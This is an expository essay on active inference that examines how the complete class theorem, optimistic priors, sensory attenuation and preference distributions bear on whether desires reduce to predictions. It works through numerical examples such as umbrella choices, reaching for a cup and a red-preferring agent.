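In *What is value* (2012), Friston and colleagues described replacing costs with priors by writing the moves of the best policy into the agent's prior over transitions. They wrote that this replacement "is related to" the complete class theorem, which they stated as the claim that any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. They acknowledged that the pair need not be unique, but suggested that replacing costs with priors over transitions in one sense resolves this ambiguity, because the agent then has beliefs and no separate costs.

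The point about uniqueness is correct, as the two umbrella carriers show. But Wald held the loss fixed and found a prior, which is much harder than finding some pair of prior and loss. If one may choose both, even doing the opposite of the forecast can be made optimal, because all rules are equally good when every act has the same loss in every state.

The replacement also involves a different kind of prior. Wald's prior is about rain, which the person's decision does not affect, while a prior over transitions describes where the agent itself will go, partly as a result of its own acts. To encode the whole loss of the umbrella problem, a distribution has to cover the outcomes of walking dry with free hands, carrying an umbrella and getting soaked. The softmax described earlier, with an inverse temperature of 1, turns their losses of 0, 1 and 4 into preferences of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and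 the probability of rain is still 0.30. This is not an exchange between belief and loss, because the agent still has two separate quantities, a forecast and a preference distribution, where decision theory has a probability and a loss.

The choice can also change. The expected free energy is 1.33 for taking the umbrella and 0.92 for going without, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home even though taking it has the lower average loss. The same effect favoured the restaurant in the lunch example, where more varied outcomes improved the score. An inverse temperature above about 3 would restore the original choice.

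Sajid and colleagues describe an "eliminative use of Bayes optimality", in which prior beliefs about the outcomes an agent works towards replace reward. They also say these beliefs express how the agent wishes to behave, which suggests that the beliefs serve the same function as reward.

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, argue for a similarly broad conclusion from physics, without the complete class theorem. They begin with one probability distribution over all possible histories of an agent and its environment. They treat the distribution over what will happen given the agent's future actions as its predictions, and the distribution with those actions left open as its preferences. They also assume that the agent responds deterministically to its environment, because people are large enough for classical mechanics to apply. From this they derive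 an expected free energy that determines how likely each course of action is. They conclude that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit set of predictions and preferences.

That conclusion does not depend on admissibility, so it covers more behaviour than Wald's theorem, but its notion of preference is very thin. The preferred histories are the ones the agent and its surroundings are likely to produce, given how the agent acts. By this definition, a waiter with shaking hands who drops one tray in ten would have preferences that include dropping one tray in ten. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) contains a related result, in which any system that settles into a steady state will appear to make Bayes-optimal decisions. The loss is minus the log evidence for the agent's own model, so it comes from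 the model the theorist attributes to the system, whereas in Wald's problem the loss is fixed before the rules are judged.

### Is any behaviour optimal under some prior?

Several papers leave out the admissibility condition. Friston (2022), in *Computational psychiatry*, writes that "for any pair of behaviours and reward functions, there exists some priors" that make the behaviour Bayes-optimal. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) makes the same claim about any pair of behaviours and preferences. Chamberlin (2023), in *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, also leaves out the reward function and takes the theorem to suggest that every behaviour, even a pathological one, is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

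A leaky umbrella is a counterexample. It is awkward to carry and lets the water through, so taking it has a loss of 5 in rain and 1 when dry, while going without has a loss of 4 in rain and 0 when dry. Taking it is worse by 1 whatever the probability of rain, so no prior justifies it under this loss.

One could save the claim by changing the loss, for example by supposing that the person is fond of the umbrella, but then the claim no longer holds for every reward function. One could also add a state of nature in which something terrible happens if the person leaves the umbrella behind, so that going without it loses 100 more than taking it. If the person gives that state a probability of 1%, that is just enough to make taking the leaky umbrella the better choice.

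Chamberlin explains symptoms in roughly this way. In Coherence Therapy, the therapist and client look for an unspoken assumption that makes the symptom necessary, often one the client formed early in life during an intense experience. Chamberlin treats the assumption as a bad prior and the symptom as the result of sound inference from it. That may well be true of a particular client, but the theorem works with a list of states that someone has already drawn up, so the therapist has to find out whether the client holds the assumption.

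A prior over the agent's own behaviour would also make the claim true. An agent that firmly expects to leave home with the leaky umbrella, and acts to make its predictions come true, will take it every time. But one can write such a prior for any behaviour, admissible or not, so in this form the strong claim is trivially true. Friston and colleagues made a similar complaint about reward in 2012, arguing that it is circular to define optimal behaviour as behaviour that maximises value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. Their answer for priors was that learning and natural selection shape them. That is a claim about where preferences come from, and the theorem has no bearing on it.

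Friston raises the worry that the theorem could seem to license Bayesian "just so" stories, explanations invented after the fact to fit whatever someone did. He replies that, more practically, the theorem lets one characterise any patient fully by her prior beliefs, assuming that she makes ideal use of them. The psychiatrist then infers her generative model from her choices or brain responses. Friston says this work is at an early stage but can be more efficient than classifying patients by their responses directly.

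This is a reasonable way to summarise behaviour, and fitted priors may predict things that a list of symptoms would not. But to infer a patient's beliefs from her choices, the psychiatrist has to assume a loss. If he assumed the first umbrella carrier's losses for the second one, he would conclude that she puts the chance of rain at 0.30, when she actually puts it at 0.46. Researchers can guard against just-so stories by comparing rival models by how well the evidence supports them, which Friston also recommends, and by checking what the models predict about new behaviour. A guarantee that some prior will fit offers no such protection, and arguably makes these stories easier to write.

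The theorem also doesn't establish whether people carry out any such calculation. Someone could arrive at a good rule by trial and error, without representing a prior or a cost. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested this by using the fact that a change in the prior can be offset by a change in the cost. They constructed different prior–cost pairs with the same optimal policy and observed how people responded when the experiment switched between them. A trial-and-error learner should keep the old policy, since it is still optimal, whereas a person who tracks the prior and the cost separately has to relearn both and may make errors for a while. The results supported the second, Bayesian strategy in a task about timing intervals, but not in one where people had to adjust their movements to a rotation of what they saw.

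*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* is more pessimistic about testing. It argues that we cannot know whether the Bayesian description fits what happens inside a system, because an outside observer can only infer the system's internal states. But Sohn and Jazayeri's experiment distinguished the two strategies using only behaviour.

### Neural networks

Neuroscientists working on active inference have also applied the theorem to neural networks in which neural activity and connection strengths both change to lower a single cost function. They argue that if such a network's decision rules are admissible, the theorem ensures that some generative model and some prior make its decisions Bayes-optimal. If they are right, one can treat the network's cost function as a variational free energy and interpret its parts as beliefs.

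The theorem does not identify the model, so the researchers looked for it in one class of networks. These have a middle layer of neurons that feed back into one another, an output layer that selects actions, and a delayed signal that strengthens or reverses earlier changes to the network's connections. The researchers derived the cost function that such a network lowers and matched it, term by term, with the free energy of a model with hidden states and actions. Activity in the middle layer corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, activity in the output layer to beliefs about decisions, and the connection strengths to the probabilities in the model. The neurons' firing thresholds correspond to priors over states and decisions. The match is exact apart from a remainder that becomes negligible over time.

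They reached this result by direct calculation, without using the theorem. They needed the calculation because the cost such a network lowers depends on its inputs, activity and connections, whereas the loss in Wald's theorem depends on the state of nature and the act.

The researchers then simulated a network of this kind in a maze. It started at the left and had 20,000 steps to reach the right edge. It could see the 11 × 11 block of cells around it, and at each decision it chose one of 256 possible sequences of four moves. At first it moved at random and failed, but with training it learned to cross efficiently. Adjusting the thresholds to raise the prior probability of moving right helped in the early sessions but hurt later, because the network kept favouring rightward moves even near a wall.

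The network's goal, however, came from the delayed signal it received after each attempt, not from its priors. The researchers had written a rule that set this signal to 0 if the network had moved far enough to the right over a certain period, 0.45 if it had moved right by less, and 0.55 if it had not moved right at all. Values below 0.5 strengthened the connections behind the recent decisions, and values above 0.5 weakened them. The researchers describe the network's preferences as implicit in this signal, which has the same function as a reward in reinforcement learning.

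## What keeps a goal-prediction from being corrected by evidence

The older form of active inference relies on optimistic priors, which have to survive evidence that they are false. If an animal's goal of eating takes the form of the prediction "I am fed", then every pang of hunger is evidence against it, and an ordinary Bayesian learner would soon accept that it is a hungry animal. The complete class theorem doesn't explain what keeps the prior fixed. Agents that score plans against a separate preference distribution avoid this problem because their forecasts can change while the distribution stays the same.

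### How precision turns a prediction into a movement

Suppose a woman's hand is at her side, 30 cm from a cup that her brain predicts she is already holding. Measured from her side, the prediction puts her hand at 30 cm, while her *proprioception*, the sense of where one's body parts are, puts it at 0 cm. As in the bath example, the brain's estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision.

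| | Precision of the prediction | Precision of the senses | Estimated position | Gap between estimate and senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses trusted | 1 | 9 | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Senses turned down | 1 | 0.25 | 24 cm | 24 cm |
| Prediction turned up | 36 | 9 | 24 cm | 24 cm |

When she trusts her senses, she perceives her hand's position more or less correctly. Perception has removed most of the error, so the reflexes have only a 3 cm gap between the hand's estimated and actual positions to work on. When her brain gives the senses less weight, the prediction outweighs the evidence that would correct it. The estimate settles at 24 cm, and only movement can close the gap. When the hand has travelled 20 cm, the estimate is 28 cm and the gap is 8 cm. At the cup the gap is zero, and the senses can regain their normal weight because their evidence now matches the prediction.

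Neuroscientists call the reduced weight on the senses during movement *sensory attenuation*. The last two rows of the table give the same estimate because only the ratio of the precisions matters, so strengthening a goal has the same effect on the estimate as discounting the evidence against it.

The two differ in how strongly they push the body to act. In the free energy formula used earlier for body temperature, this push is the gap multiplied by the precision of the senses, which comes to 27 in the first row, 6 in the second and 216 in the third. If attenuation affected the reflexes too, the woman would be more convinced that her hand was near the cup and would make less effort to get it there. So the reflexes have to keep responding strongly to the gap while the parts of the brain that estimate the hand's position give the same sensory signals little weight. Even the simplest version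 of the mechanism therefore needs different precisions at different levels of the nervous system.

### The zero-sum objection

Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding the mug. A prediction strong enough to work as a desire can't also work as a belief, because the evidence that should update it has lost its weight. The agent would have to stop perceiving its own movement until the movement was over, but people adjust a reach in mid-course when something disturbs it.

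Suppose somebody knocks the woman's arm back by 10 cm. If she trusted her senses, her estimate of its position would move by 9 cm, but with her senses turned down it moves by only 2 cm. Her reflexes would still pull harder, because the gap between her estimate and her arm's actual position has widened by 8 cm, so the arm might recover without her help. But she would barely notice the knock, so she could hardly use it to decide, for example, to put out her other hand.

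In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) reports a related worry from Wolfgang Schwartz. On most versions of the theory, what a person perceives is the brain's best current prediction about the world. Taken literally, this means a woman reaches for a cup because she hallucinates that she is already holding it, which Klein calls absurd. He suggests that predictions about actions would do better than predictions about states, because the organism could then accurately represent both its problem and its progress.

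Hunger makes the objection harder to answer. A reach lasts about a second, and the brain could plausibly misjudge the hand's position for that long. But *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) proposes that the model keeps expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine. People in a famine know they are hungry. If the expectation persists by suppressing signals from the body, it is hard to see why those signals are so vivid.

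One answer is that making a prediction more precise reduces the weight of sensory evidence only within the same channel. Some philosophers base a theory of motivation on this idea. They propose that a motive to pick up a cup depends on a prediction that one will pick it up, and that this prediction is too precise for any realistic amount of evidence to revise. While the prediction lasts, trying to pick up the cup is the only way to reduce the error, which is why a motive leads to action when merely seeing a cup doesn't. At lower levels, the prediction divides into precise predictions about how the arm will feel, which lead the brain to discount proprioception, and imprecise predictions about the cup's position and width, which sight easily corrects. If someone slides the cup to the left as a woman reaches for it, she sees it move, her brain revises its prediction of how her arm will feel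 when it gets there, and her arm follows.

This accounts for much mid-course correction. It also fits research on skilled performers who "choke" under pressure. Much of that research attributes choking to attending too closely to one's own body, though some researchers attribute it to distraction by irrelevant things nearby. But the woman can also see that her hand is not yet at the cup. If her brain still gives weight to what she sees, some part of it has an accurate estimate of where the hand is, alongside a prediction of where it is going that the estimate doesn't change. Yon and colleagues would accept this, because they allow that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish belief-like from desire-like information, and deny only that the distinction is missing at every level.

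### Sensory attenuation in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on sensory attenuation use touch. In 2003 Sukhwinder Shergill, Paul Bays, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger. Each person was told to press exactly as hard as the other just had, but the force rose by nearly 40% on each turn. In a second test, a machine pressed on a person's finger and the person had to reproduce the force. People pressed too hard when they used their other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to make the machine press. A push that people make directly on their own body apparently feels weaker than an equal push from outside.

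Noham Wolpe and colleagues tested 325 adults aged 18 to 88 in 2016 and found the effect in 98% of them, with stronger attenuation in older people. In 2013, Harriet Brown, Friston and colleagues showed that a simulated active inference agent makes the same mistake in the force-matching task if it lowers the precision of its senses while it acts. When they removed the attenuation, the mistake disappeared. Defenders also cite movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, in which researchers have found disrupted attenuation. One would expect this if people have trouble starting to move when they can't discount the evidence that they aren't moving, though such diseases also have many other effects.

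These results show that attenuation is real and that nobody invented it to rescue the theory, but they are much weaker evidence that attenuation turns predictions into movements. An older explanation is that the brain uses a copy of its motor command to predict the touch that the movement will cause, then subtracts this prediction from what it feels. That account treats the goal, the command and the estimate of what is happening as separate, and it predicts the same mistake. The simulation shows that active inference can also produce the mistake, but it doesn't show which account is correct.

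The experiments also found weakened touch on a finger that stayed still while the other hand pressed it. In the reaching example, the theory most needs the brain to discount a different signal, the position of the limb that is about to move. The joystick result suggests that attenuation is selective, since moving the joystick did not dull the touch in the same way. This supports separate precisions for separate channels and counts against any version of the theory in which moving requires a general suspension of the senses. A more direct test would measure how much, if at all, people misjudge the position of a limb as they start to move it. Even that would reveal little about goals like eating, where the prediction has to resist correction for hours.

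### Klein's dilemma

Giving less weight to the senses protects a prediction from evidence, even when the evidence should change it. Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, builds on the philosopher David Lewis's remark that any values can go with any degrees of belief. According to Junker and colleagues' account of his argument, a prediction has to be unrevisable to drive action, because otherwise the agent could remove the error by revising the prediction instead of acting. But the agent also has to be able to revise the prediction on learning that the action is no longer worth taking. Their example is someone who predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water" and then learns that the water is contaminated.

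Evidence can change a goal-prediction too much if the prediction rests on few past occasions, and too little if it rests on many. Suppose it rests on 20 past occasions of thirst, and the person drank on 19 of them, giving it a probability of 95%. The person then gets lost in a desert and spends ten thirsty hours without finding water. If each hour counts as an occasion, the probability falls to 19 in 30, or 63%, and the motive to look for water weakens just when the person needs it most. Now suppose the prediction rests on a million occasions. Ten dry hours leave it at almost exactly 95%, but so do ten occasions of refusing to drink from a contaminated tap.

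The obvious repair is to add an exception, such as "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". Ordinary Bayesian updating can't apply the exception, because it would also let hours without water weaken the prediction. The agent needs a special rule that revises the prediction in some circumstances and protects it in all others. One exception isn't enough. A person dying of thirst may reasonably drink the contaminated water, someone due for surgery in the morning shouldn't drink even clean water, and someone with a sick child may leave the last glass for the child. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Junker and colleagues find it highly implausible that people's beliefs are this complicated, or that people are born with expectations fitted to nearly every situation. On the Humean view, a person who hears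 about the contamination wants tap water less and bottled drinks more, and the rest of their beliefs can stay responsive to evidence.

The count of combinations somewhat overstates the problem, since an agent need not store a separate prediction for each one. It could give each condition a weight and add up the weights, much as a Humean agent adds up utilities. But the weights would then measure how much the agent minds illness or cares about the child, and the exceptions to "I drink water" would amount to reasons for not wanting the water. Klein (2018) judged the existing proposals "either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable". Using weights avoids the intractability by writing the desires into the predictions.

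A better reply is that the agent's predictions are arranged in levels. The agent can hold "I am hydrated" fixed and let everything below it, including "I drink from the tap", respond to evidence. When it learns that the tap water is contaminated, it changes only its view of which acts lead to hydration. This reply handles the water example quite well, but it doesn't explain how people's final goals can change or conflict, as when a hunger striker overrides a goal that is presumably as rigid as any.

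### Making stubbornness a matter of degree

To explain the hunger striker, Van de Cruys and colleagues deny that any goal is fixed at the top. They say that social or ideological expectations can temporarily gain more precision than expectations about the body. They describe a state's direction of fit as a "constant negotiation", in which a prediction's resistance to evidence depends on how confident the agent is that it can bring the predicted state about. A child may see herself as brilliant at maths and work to live up to it, then do badly and conclude that she isn't so good after all. Her goal has become a belief that she revises. Confidence also affects placebo treatments. Patients who expect relief get some, with measurable effects as far down as the spinal cord, and the size of the effect varies with how confident the experimenters make them. Patients who expect too much are soon disappointed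 and stop trusting such expectations.

Van de Cruys and colleagues would reject Klein's choice between revisable and unrevisable predictions. On their account, the agent's model contains expectations about when to act on a prediction error and when to revise the prediction, and the agent learns these as it learns everything else. They add that whether a prediction is corrected depends partly on where it operates, since precise predictions about the body are especially well placed to trigger movement.

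One problem for the theory is that people often keep wanting things they no longer expect to get. A person lost in the desert grows less and less sure of finding water without wanting it any less. A terminally ill patient can fully accept the prognosis and still want to live. If the strength of a desire depended on how attainable its goal seemed, both desires should fade. The theory can exempt thirst, because Van de Cruys and colleagues allow that some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. But then the odds would affect how strongly we want most things, except for a few innate goals, and many hopeless wishes, such as wanting a dead friend back, don't look innate.

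The philosopher Andy Clark, who co-wrote *Controlled Optimism*, has also proposed that desires are *counterfactual predictions*. As Junker and colleagues report his view, these are predictions of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. "If I reached out, I would feel the cup" is true while the woman's hand is still at her side, so she wouldn't need to be wrong about where her hand is. The prediction resembles a belief because it forecasts the result of an action, and a desire because it is ready to bring that result about.

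But a conditional prediction that is already true produces no error, and the mechanism needs error to move the arm. The woman could hold hundreds of such predictions without moving. Clark therefore adds that she predicts she is already in the desired state, and that the relative precision of such predictions determines how strongly they motivate her. This restores the error, and with it the conflict between the prediction and what she senses. The conditional form explains how someone can consider an action without taking it, but precision still has to explain why they take one action and not another. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024), a later reply, leaves much the same question open, because it starts from the idea that the brain prioritises certain predictions, and the critics want to know what sets those priorities.

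Any such adjustment also has to be quick. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, points out that when a lion is approaching, it is no use getting the right answer in the long run. In the standard version of the theory, the higher levels of the brain receive only the prediction error. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal only registers "wrong", the brain has to try guess after guess. If the signal carries the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it is as large as a description of the elephant, which the brain could have sent instead. Klein accepts that narrower predictive models work, including models of motor control, where a fast response can matter more than a compact signal. He argues that a mathematical description of behaviour doesn't show that a brain could carry it out in time.

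### Predictions that people hope are wrong

People often confidently predict things they don't want. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) imagine someone who knows from experience that they will drink too much on a night out, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people act to fulfil their predictions, these precautions make no sense. Expecting to drink too much should push the person to drink, and every glass they refuse should increase their prediction error. Their friends, who now expect the same thing, should be encouraging them to drink. Sun and Firestone also note that people who expect a stock market crash don't try to cause one.

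A defender can easily explain the crash, because expecting the market to fall involves no precise prediction about one's own muscles and so doesn't engage the reflexes. Drinking is harder to explain because it does involve the drinker's own arm. Sun and Firestone consider two further replies. One is that the drinker doesn't really predict overdrinking, but then people would have to be remarkably ignorant of their own predictions. The other is that the prediction is "I will drink too much, or I will prevent it", but this doesn't explain why the drinker would do the second rather than the first.

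They also argue that "optimistic" is defined in terms of desire. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day alone in meditation, while someone else's is a feast with friends, because they want different things. If precision goes to the predictions the agent would like to come true, then desire determines where precision goes, and the theory has not removed desire.

To avoid this, precision has to come from a source that can be identified without asking what the person wants. Van de Cruys and colleagues name several. Some predictions are precise from birth, and others become precise through repetition or by picking up the expectations of parents and friends. Progress that beats expectations also helps people adopt a goal. Repetition explains why a habitual drinker goes out and drinks as predicted, but it has more trouble explaining why a habitual gambler asks a casino to ban him. His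 expectation of gambling is as well rehearsed as any he has, so on this account he should gamble rather than ask for the ban.

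## Whether beliefs and desires remain separate

When a prediction works as a goal, one state has to both describe the world and change it, and this dual role causes most of the trouble with stubborn predictions. Agents that rank plans by expected free energy avoid the problem by keeping their forecasts and preferences separate. Yet Friston and his colleagues describe both kinds of agent in much the same way, as having beliefs and no separate desires. They could mean that desires don't exist, or that desires exist and are a kind of prediction, much as lightning is a kind of electrical discharge. Or the mathematics may simply give desire a new name.

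### The desert landscape

The philosopher W. V. Quine described the wish to believe in as few kinds of thing as possible as a taste for desert landscapes. In 2013 Andy Clark applied the image to a theory of mind in which, in words that Junker and colleagues quote, "there are neither goals nor reward signals as such". Clark resisted this view at the time, but Friston endorsed it, at least in places, in a 2019 reply to him. In 2020 Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark wrote that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

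The desert landscape view is more plausible than its bleak name suggests. Biologists once thought that living matter contained a vital force, and they dropped the idea when chemistry could explain life without it. Scientists could likewise drop desire if predictions explained everything it used to explain. Active inference already covers perception and reflex movement with one kind of state and one process. Yon and colleagues, who oppose the view, grant that one can describe even a bacterium or a birch tree as if it had a predictive model of its surroundings. Given this breadth, a separate faculty of desire looks like a special addition for a few animals.

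In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst explains how active inference reverses the usual account of behaviour. We ordinarily say that a desire produces behaviour, which leads to the outcome the agent expected. In active inference, the expectation of the outcome produces the behaviour, and the feeling of wanting merely accompanies it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy accepts the consequence that people act to reduce prediction error and not because of what they want.

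Planning looks like the hardest case, since choosing between plans seems to require caring about where they lead. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston argue in their 2022 textbook that scoring plans by expected free energy amounts to giving the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. Its preference for a plan is then a belief about what it will do and encounter, which "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". On this reading, the subject in the maze believes that it usually ends up with rewards, infers that a creature like that would probably visit the cue, and fulfils that prediction. It doesn't go there because the reward is worth having. C is a list of probabilities that add up to one, like any forecast, and the agent arrives at its plan by inference.

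Dewhurst prefers to revise the idea of desire rather than eliminate it, so scientists could keep the word for predictions that lead to action. Clark compares such predictions to Ruth Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe and command at once. One of Millikan's examples is the honeybee's dance, which shows other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there. But no dance can show bees where nectar is and direct them to stay where they are. People often think that something good is available and that they should not go after it, which is a reason to doubt that their goals work as the dance does.

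Dewhurst also points out that these predictions don't look much like ordinary beliefs. In everyday talk someone either believes that it is raining or doesn't, whereas a prediction assigns a probability, and many of the brain's predictions concern edges and gradients of light. So even a successful reduction would replace both beliefs and desires with something less familiar, rather than turn desires into beliefs in the everyday sense.

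### Where the agent keeps what it wants

Junker and colleagues think that defenders of the desert landscape and their critics have both conflated two kinds of theory. The first kind, based on optimistic priors, does reduce desires to predictions, and it faces Klein's dilemma and the other difficulties that come with stubbornness. The second kind, on which plans are scored by expected free energy, dates to 2015 by their account. They consider it Humean, although its inventors describe it in anti-Humean language.

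The argument that beliefs and desires remain separate rests on two facts about C, which encodes the agent's prior preferences. The agent uses C to judge plans, and it doesn't revise C when it revises its model of how the world works, which is held in A and B. In one example, an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue but doesn't yet know which parts of its surroundings are which colour. It explores and finds only blue. It updates A to predict blue everywhere, but C still encodes the preference for red, so the agent expects to see blue while wanting to see red.

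The frustrated preference still affects what the agent does. Suppose C gives 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue, and the agent forecasts the colour of each room by counting, starting from one imaginary sighting of each colour. After eight blue sightings in a room, it gives that room a 0.1 chance of being red on the next visit, the reverse of its preferences. Leaving novelty aside, the expected free energy is 2.08 for going back to that room and 1.20 for going to a room it has never visited, where it still forecasts even odds. The agent favours the lower value, so if a new door opens, it will favour going through it. An agent whose preferences had followed its experience, with 0.1 on red and 0.9 on blue, would score the familiar room at 0.33 and the new one at 1.20, and would tend to stay where it was.

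By Junker and colleagues' test, which looks at how the agent uses a distribution, C functions as a desire. A defender of the desert landscape view, which replaces desires with beliefs, could reply that C is still a belief, but about the agent itself: "given the kind of creature I am, I will see red". But then a lifetime of blue rooms would be evidence against C, and the agent ought to give it up. We wouldn't say that the red-loving agent is mistaken to keep it.

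Friston has since co-authored a paper that takes much the same position. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin et al., 2026) holds that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire. The agent's beliefs about hidden states and about its model are the belief-like part, and its preferences over observations are the desire-like part. An agent can therefore take itself to be in one state while wanting an outcome it doesn't have. Wilson and colleagues need this separation because they follow the philosopher Donald Davidson in defining agency as action caused by beliefs and desires. But their position is hard to reconcile with the textbook's claim that belief replaces value.

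The argument from C depends on how the agent learns. Modellers usually fix C by hand, and they have written far more about updating A and B. But in 2021 Noor Sajid and others proposed a rule by which an agent learns C from the outcomes it observes, using the same kind of counting it uses to learn A. Under that rule, the red-loving agent would gradually come to prefer blue, and its desires would converge on its expectations. Junker and colleagues conclude that a separate matrix isn't enough to keep desires distinct from beliefs. Either preferences change in their own way, and the theory is Humean, or they change with everything else, and the earlier difficulties return.

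A model that keeps beliefs and desires separate can also describe people who want something but don't pursue it. Junker and colleagues give the example of a dieter who can work out that a cake would satisfy her preference for rich food and still choose something healthier, because her plan to diet has high precision. With only optimistic priors, she has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake, and no other state represents her desire to eat it.

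Junker and colleagues are less convincing on Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally good bales of hay. They argue that if precision alone selects a prediction and the two predictions are equally precise, nothing can favour one bale. Random noise could break the tie, as it does when an agent that scores plans chooses between two with the same score. They answer that noise would make the options unequal and so deny that such cases exist. But the bales can remain equally attractive while chance settles which one the donkey walks to.

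### Whether the free energy principle removes desire anyway

Someone could accept all this about C and still think that a deeper theory eliminates desire. According to Friston's *free energy principle*, anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to model its surroundings and reduce free energy. If this is what living things are really doing, then talk of goals and drives might be a loose way of describing it, just as "the sun rises" loosely describes the earth's rotation.

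Junker and colleagues reply that this depends on how one reads the principle. If it is a claim about mechanisms, organisms persist because something inside them reduces free energy. That would exclude desires only if no such mechanism could contain them. Agents with a C matrix look like a counterexample, since they reduce free energy when they perceive and still keep their preferences separate. If the principle is instead a claim about description, any persisting system can be described as if it reduced free energy, whatever goes on inside it. Rocks, oil drops and people all fit this description despite being very different inside, so fitting it can't show whether people have desires.

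Variational and expected free energy are different quantities, so a researcher can model decisions with expected free energy without taking a view on what it takes for a system to exist. Ryan Smith and his co-authors argued in 2022 that the free energy principle is compatible with ordinary talk of desires, because some terms in the formula for expected free energy play the role of desires.

The reply succeeds, but it weakens the principle as a theory of motivation. On the descriptive reading, the principle supports neither the desert landscape nor any rival account of why people act. Yon and colleagues want to distinguish systems that have predictions about the future, such as animals, from systems that don't, such as viruses. They can't do so with a description that fits both equally well.

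### Forecast and target

The notation has helped to keep the dispute alive. Papers on active inference often write the preference distribution as P(o). This is also the usual symbol for the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a generative model gives to an observation after averaging over all the hidden states:

P(o) = Σ P(o | s) P(s)

When Parr and Friston set out the standard theory in *Generalised free energy and active inference* (2019), they described the agent's preferences as the same thing as its model's marginal likelihood, rather than only using the same symbol for both. Champion, Bowman and colleagues object in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the generative model contains only one marginal distribution over observations, the marginal likelihood, so the preferences must be something else. If the two were the same, P(red) for the red-loving agent in a familiar room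 would have to be both 0.1, the probability it expects, and 0.9, the probability it prefers.

Champion and colleagues therefore use two distributions. The *forecast* F combines the agent's beliefs about its current state with its A and B matrices to give the probability of each outcome under a plan. The *target* T gives the outcomes the agent wants. In the formula for expected free energy, F replaces Q and T replaces C, which makes it clear that the two distributions in the risk term have different sources.

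They also show what happens when a derivation ignores the difference. Write P(· | C) for probabilities in a version of the model that includes the preferences. Suppose that adding the preferences changes neither the probability of an observation in a given state nor the probability of a state given an observation. It is harmless to assume that the observations stay the same, because wanting a reward doesn't change what an empty arm looks like. But if the agent's inferences about states also stay the same, Bayes' rule gives two expressions for the probability of a state given an observation, one with the preferences and one without. Both contain P(o | s), which cancels when they are set equal, and rearranging what remains gives

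P(s) / P(s | C) = P(o) / P(o | C)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the state, so P(s) equals P(s | C) times a constant. Both distributions sum to one, so the constant must be one, and the agent's prior over states is identical to its preferences over states.

Suppose a hungry animal gives a probability of 0.2 to being well fed, while its preferences give that state 0.9. It then gets a bodily signal of fullness that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the animal is well fed. The signal raises the animal's belief from 0.2 to 0.69, and would raise the preferred probability from 0.9 to 0.99. The two results agree only if the animal starts out believing it is as well fed as it wants to be, which is an optimistic prior. So treating the target as an ordinary part of the model turns the newer theory back into the older one. Champion and colleagues find this problem in earlier papers and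 say that recent treatments, including the 2022 textbook, avoid it.

Forecast and target might coincide at the steady state that a system settles into. In some of Friston's later work, this state is the target, and the marginal likelihood could describe it too. A healthy person, for example, expects a body temperature of 37°C and, in this sense, also prefers it. Champion and colleagues reply that a system isn't always at its steady state. Someone lost in the snow expects their temperature to fall but wants it to rise, and a theory of desire has to explain cases like this.

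The formal point shows that preferences are an additional ingredient, but it doesn't prove that the target is a desire. An agent could have two distributions that were both beliefs, such as forecasts from two weather stations. We still need Junker and colleagues' argument about how the agent uses C to establish what kind of ingredient preferences are.

### Putting preferences inside the model

Parr and Friston tried to put preferences into the generative model, so that a single objective would cover perception and planning. In the standard scheme, an agent perceives by reducing variational free energy, and it needs a special prior that favours plans with low expected free energy. Under their alternative, *generalised free energy*, the agent treats future observations as hidden states, which it doesn't know yet but can have beliefs about. The model includes a prior over observations, which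 is the preference distribution for future times and flat for past times, so what the agent wants can't alter its view of what has already happened.

For each future step, the new objective is the sum of risk, ambiguity and a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs about states depart from what its transition probabilities imply. Because the model contains the agent's preferences, states that tend to produce preferred observations come to seem more probable. Parr and Friston call this an optimistic distortion.

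In a simulation of the maze with the cue, agents using the two schemes behaved almost identically, going first to the cue and then to the reward. Before the first move, both inferred that they would go to the cue next. For the steps after that, however, the standard agent believed it would stay at the cue, while the generalised agent believed it would end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. The generalised agent's optimistic forecast was more accurate, since both agents did go on to an arm. An expectation influenced by preferences can therefore be accurate when the agent is able to bring it about.

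Parr and Friston go further and suggest that such beliefs are necessary for action. They write that without the belief that we will eat dinner, we would have no reason to shop for ingredients. But a shopper only has to want dinner and think shopping makes it more likely. People apply for jobs they don't expect to get, and buy lottery tickets knowing they will almost certainly lose.

Even under generalised free energy, belief and desire don't merge completely. The preferences remain a separate factor with their own numbers, although the agent's forecast depends on both its knowledge and its preferences. Parr and Friston accept that one can no longer interpret these preferences as the model's evidence. If the red-loving agent has learned that every room is equally blue, its preference for red has no effect on where it expects to be, because no room offers a better chance of red than any other.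 If the rooms differed, its expectations would lean towards those with the best chance of red.

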